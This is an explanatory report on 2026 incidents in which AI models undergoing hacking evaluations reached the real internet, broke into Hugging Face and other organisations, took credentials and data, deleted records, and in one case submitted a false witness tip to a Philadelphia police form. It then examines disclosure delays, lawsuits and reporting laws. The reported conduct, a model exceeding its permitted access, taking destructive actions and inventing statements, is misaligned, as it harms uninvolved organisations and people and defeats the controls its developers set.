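AI companies test how well their models can hack to decide what safeguards to add before release. They run the tests in a supposedly sealed environment, with the filters that stop customers from launching attacks switched off. In 2026, models in these tests, and in one more ordinary exercise, acted on the real internet without permission. They entered other organisations' systems, took data and sent a false tip to a police website. There was no customer or deployer between the developer and the organisations it harmed, so the argument over who made the decision, which dominates the Workday case, hardly arises.

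### The cases

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found and stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI later described these events in a technical report. OpenAI's models had taken four private code repositories, some credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and had copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

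OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic at first reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September it disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of a Claude model.

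In the Philadelphia case, which involved no hacking, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on the city police's site for unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote on the tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

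In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed nothing similar, which did not mean nothing had happened. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These are the dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases:

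| Case | Harm | Developer found out | Affected organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except for one it could not reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

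### Why it took so long

Once they knew, the companies told the victims fairly quickly. OpenAI took less than a day, and Anthropic took three days for its first three break-ins. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, which is harder to defend for a one-paragraph message. Most of the police's 81-day wait came earlier, though, because Anthropic did not notice the tip for 72 days.

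Anthropic had the records of the April runs on its own systems the whole time, and when it searched them, it found all three break-ins by the following day. A law that gives a company 15 days from discovery to report does not cover the months before the company looks, and may even reward it for looking less often.

OpenAI received early warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call team advised no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and made some fixes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet the next day. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some of these signals. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, those dates would probably be its best evidence.

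The delay matters even if the developer does not misuse what its model took. Claude got into the three organisations through basic security flaws such as weak passwords, which a criminal could also have used. The organisations had no reason to fix those flaws until they heard from Anthropic.

Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to a regulator, Anthropic would not have looked, and two organisations might still not know that anyone had broken in.

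### What the companies explained

OpenAI gave the fullest explanation. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was among those asking for more details three days after OpenAI's first announcement. The later technical report covers the missed warnings as well as the attack. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved.

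OpenAI was less forthcoming about others affected by the incident. In its updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, one of which they used as a staging post. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services but did not mention the account holders, who are also non-users and depend on the services to pass the message on.

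In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been told they had no internet access and believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were inclined to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July based only on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

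The account of the damage also changed. In July Anthropic wrote that in one case Claude had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September summary of the same case adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people running the organisation needed to know about the deletions in July, and one hopes Anthropic told them privately.

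I don't think this justifies delaying disclosure. Anthropic said it had limited its first analysis so that it could disclose quickly, and an organisation with weak passwords is better off with an incomplete warning on 27 July than a complete one in September. But a company that publishes early should label its explanation as provisional and be slower to publish the parts that excuse its own conduct.

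Anthropic has not named the organisations it broke into and initially released only one lightly redacted transcript, saying that it wanted to protect those organisations. That is a good reason to withhold the transcripts from the public, but not from the affected organisations, each of which needs a full record of what the model did inside its systems to know what to repair.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic said it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms. Because the police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned, the victim's relatives cannot know whether a model invented a witness to the killing during a test. However, the tip reached no one who could have acted on it.

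### How the victims reacted

Hugging Face was more forgiving than Philadelphia's police. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Philadelphia's police announced the false tip before Anthropic's report came out, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) shows, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has not named its other victims, so outsiders cannot ask for their views.

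The difference in reactions is understandable. Hugging Face is an AI company that has OpenAI as a customer and shares its interest in research on how models behave. The police had no such relationship with Anthropic, and false tips can waste detectives' time and raise families' hopes. A small business that had lost customer records might well react like the police.

The models that attacked Hugging Face had their safety filters switched off. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to the programme that gives security teams wider access to its models.

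OpenAI and Anthropic have announced help with investigation and repairs, but no payments. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens, and so far it appears to be paying for that work itself. It could not claim under the EU's product liability rules, which compensate only individuals. Its simplest route to compensation may be California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a hacked system sue for losses.

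### The lawsuits

A nonprofit, rather than Hugging Face itself, has sued OpenAI under that law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the suit in San Francisco on 29 September, alleging that about 700 agents took part in the break-in (ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). It argues that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that develops or uses an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

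The new law rules out the most obvious defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. Showing that the agents' actions count as OpenAI's would not prove this. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July would help, though they concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face's. OpenAI may also have a separate defence because the nonprofit was not the party that suffered the loss.

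State governments have been more aggressive. Fifteen of them demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued under the state's unfair competition law. He called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of failing to give details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

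OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a poor answer to Hugging Face, because a company that knows a problem is industry-wide has more reason to take precautions.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. But any civil penalties, like Cruise's fines, would go to the government, not the victim.

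### Who has to report what

None of the main AI incident laws requires a developer to tell the organisation it harmed:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who gets the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful models | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | In force since 1 January 2026 |
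| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list of serious incidents | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its financial services department | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system on the EU market | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | General start date was 2 August 2026, but rules classifying uses such as hiring and credit as high-risk wait until December 2027 |
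| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data | 72 hours to report to the authority, and no undue delay in telling people at high risk | The data protection authority and, in serious cases, the people affected | In force since 2018 |

California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. It applies when an incident kills or injures someone, or causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also applies when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the break-in and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception provision could have applied. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, though that is open to argument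 because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong. The law gives the state a way to learn of the worst events, but companies' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state plans to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year. Even if the law had applied, Hugging Face could not have used a records request to the emergency office to find out whose model had broken in.

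New York's law sets a shorter deadline but is narrow in the same way. Article 73 defines harm more broadly, to include serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. But it covers only high-risk systems on the market, so it does not apply to a research prototype in a hacking test.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. This rule might well cover an attack by a model already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. However, these reports go to officials rather than to the organisations harmed.

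Governments need the reports because they can see patterns across companies that no single victim could. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies and notified each agency, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But the person whose system has the vulnerability is usually best placed to limit the damage.

### Breach notification

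Data protection law has had rules on telling affected people for years. The GDPR requires a company that loses people's personal data to tell them directly if the loss puts them at high risk. The company must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and what it is doing about it, and give them a contact. It does not have to write to each person if, for example, it had encrypted the data. If individual letters would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement instead.

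The duty to report a data breach falls on the organisation that held the data, which in these cases is the victim. Suppose a Dutch travel agency keeps customers' addresses and passport numbers, and a model under test copies 300 of the records on 10 April. The agency doesn't notice. The developer finds out on 24 July and tells the agency on 27 July, 108 days after the copying. The agency's 72-hour limit for reporting to the Dutch regulator starts only then, so it has until 30 July. It must also warn its customers without undue delay if they are at high risk.

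The developer knew three days before the agency did and has no clear duty under the GDPR to tell anyone. A regulator might argue that the developer became responsible for the records by copying them, but the GDPR's articles on breaches contain no such rule. KQED found the same imbalance in California, where the law requires hacked companies to disclose a data breach but did not require OpenAI to disclose that its models had done the hacking.

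Hugging Face told its users in a notice on 16 July that it was still checking whether customers were affected and would contact any who were. It also apologised for the disruption. OpenAI had caused the disruption, but it did not receive the alert that led it to discover this until three days later.

### Whether admitting harm invites lawsuits

AI developers have a financial reason to keep quiet. If a model breaks into a firm that hasn't noticed, telling the firm lets it bring a claim it otherwise wouldn't have. Suppose telling the firm costs the developer $200,000 in repairs and legal fees, and a cover-up would cost $5 million if it came out. Staying silent is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 4%.

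The letters, the subpoena and two lawsuits all followed OpenAI's announcement, which seems to confirm the fear. But OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long, and the lawsuits would have been worse if it had tried. Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement, and its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, according to OpenAI's report. Anthropic told its victims even though they had noticed nothing and it had a much better chance of keeping the harm secret.

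Hospitals have tested the fear over a longer period. Doctors' lawyers traditionally advised them to admit nothing after a mistake. From 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals did the opposite. They investigated injuries promptly, told patients what had gone wrong, and offered compensation when the care had been unreasonable, while continuing to defend care they thought had been reasonable. Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the change:

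| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

The hospitals also spent less on compensation and lawyers. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period, so the study can't show that openness caused all of this. The hospital system also insures itself and employs its own doctors, so it may not be typical. A later study by some of the same researchers compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that had not. The gains were smaller and uneven, but the participating hospitals' liability record did not get worse. This last finding is the more useful one for a company that fears a flood of claims.

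Apologies without compensation do less to prevent lawsuits. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce doctors' risk of being sued, and increased it for doctors who do not perform surgery. One explanation is that an apology alerts the patient to a mistake, but the patient still needs a lawyer to get compensation. AI companies that publish a detailed report and offer no compensation are closer to doctors who only apologise than to the University of Michigan's hospitals, which also offered compensation for their mistakes.

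The comparison with hospitals has limits. Patients know their hospital and often want to keep using it, while the victims of a test have never dealt with the team that ran it. A fault in a widely copied model could harm thousands at once, whereas a hospital's error usually harms one person. A settlement with Hugging Face would not bind Bonta, who sued on behalf of the state. Still, break-ins during tests are among the easier cases to settle, because there are few victims, the developer has a record of nearly everything the model did, and the losses are mostly repair bills.

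### What incident records show

Such offers seem to be rare more widely. Xiao and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents and found a remedy in only 15%. They sorted the responses by four aims (acknowledging harm, attributing responsibility, providing remedies, and changing the system) and found that most of what companies do is aimed at acknowledging harm. The 2026 test cases are somewhat better, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that their models were to blame and changed how they run tests, but the cases look much the same on payment.

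Public databases offer victims limited help. The AI Incident Database and similar projects collect thousands of reports, mostly from the news, which researchers can use to see which failures recur. But they cannot include incidents that nobody disclosed, and a business cannot look itself up if the only published account omits its name. KQED asked how often models had acted in unintended ways at companies that chose not to disclose it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say.

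The organisations also had no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic's exercise picked web pages at random, and their owners did not know that a model would try out tasks on them. Nothing in the Philadelphia tip showed that software had written it. It read like a person's recollection and asked the police to get in touch. If the model had added that it was an AI system running a test for Anthropic, and given an address for complaints, anyone who opened the message could have identified it on 18 July.
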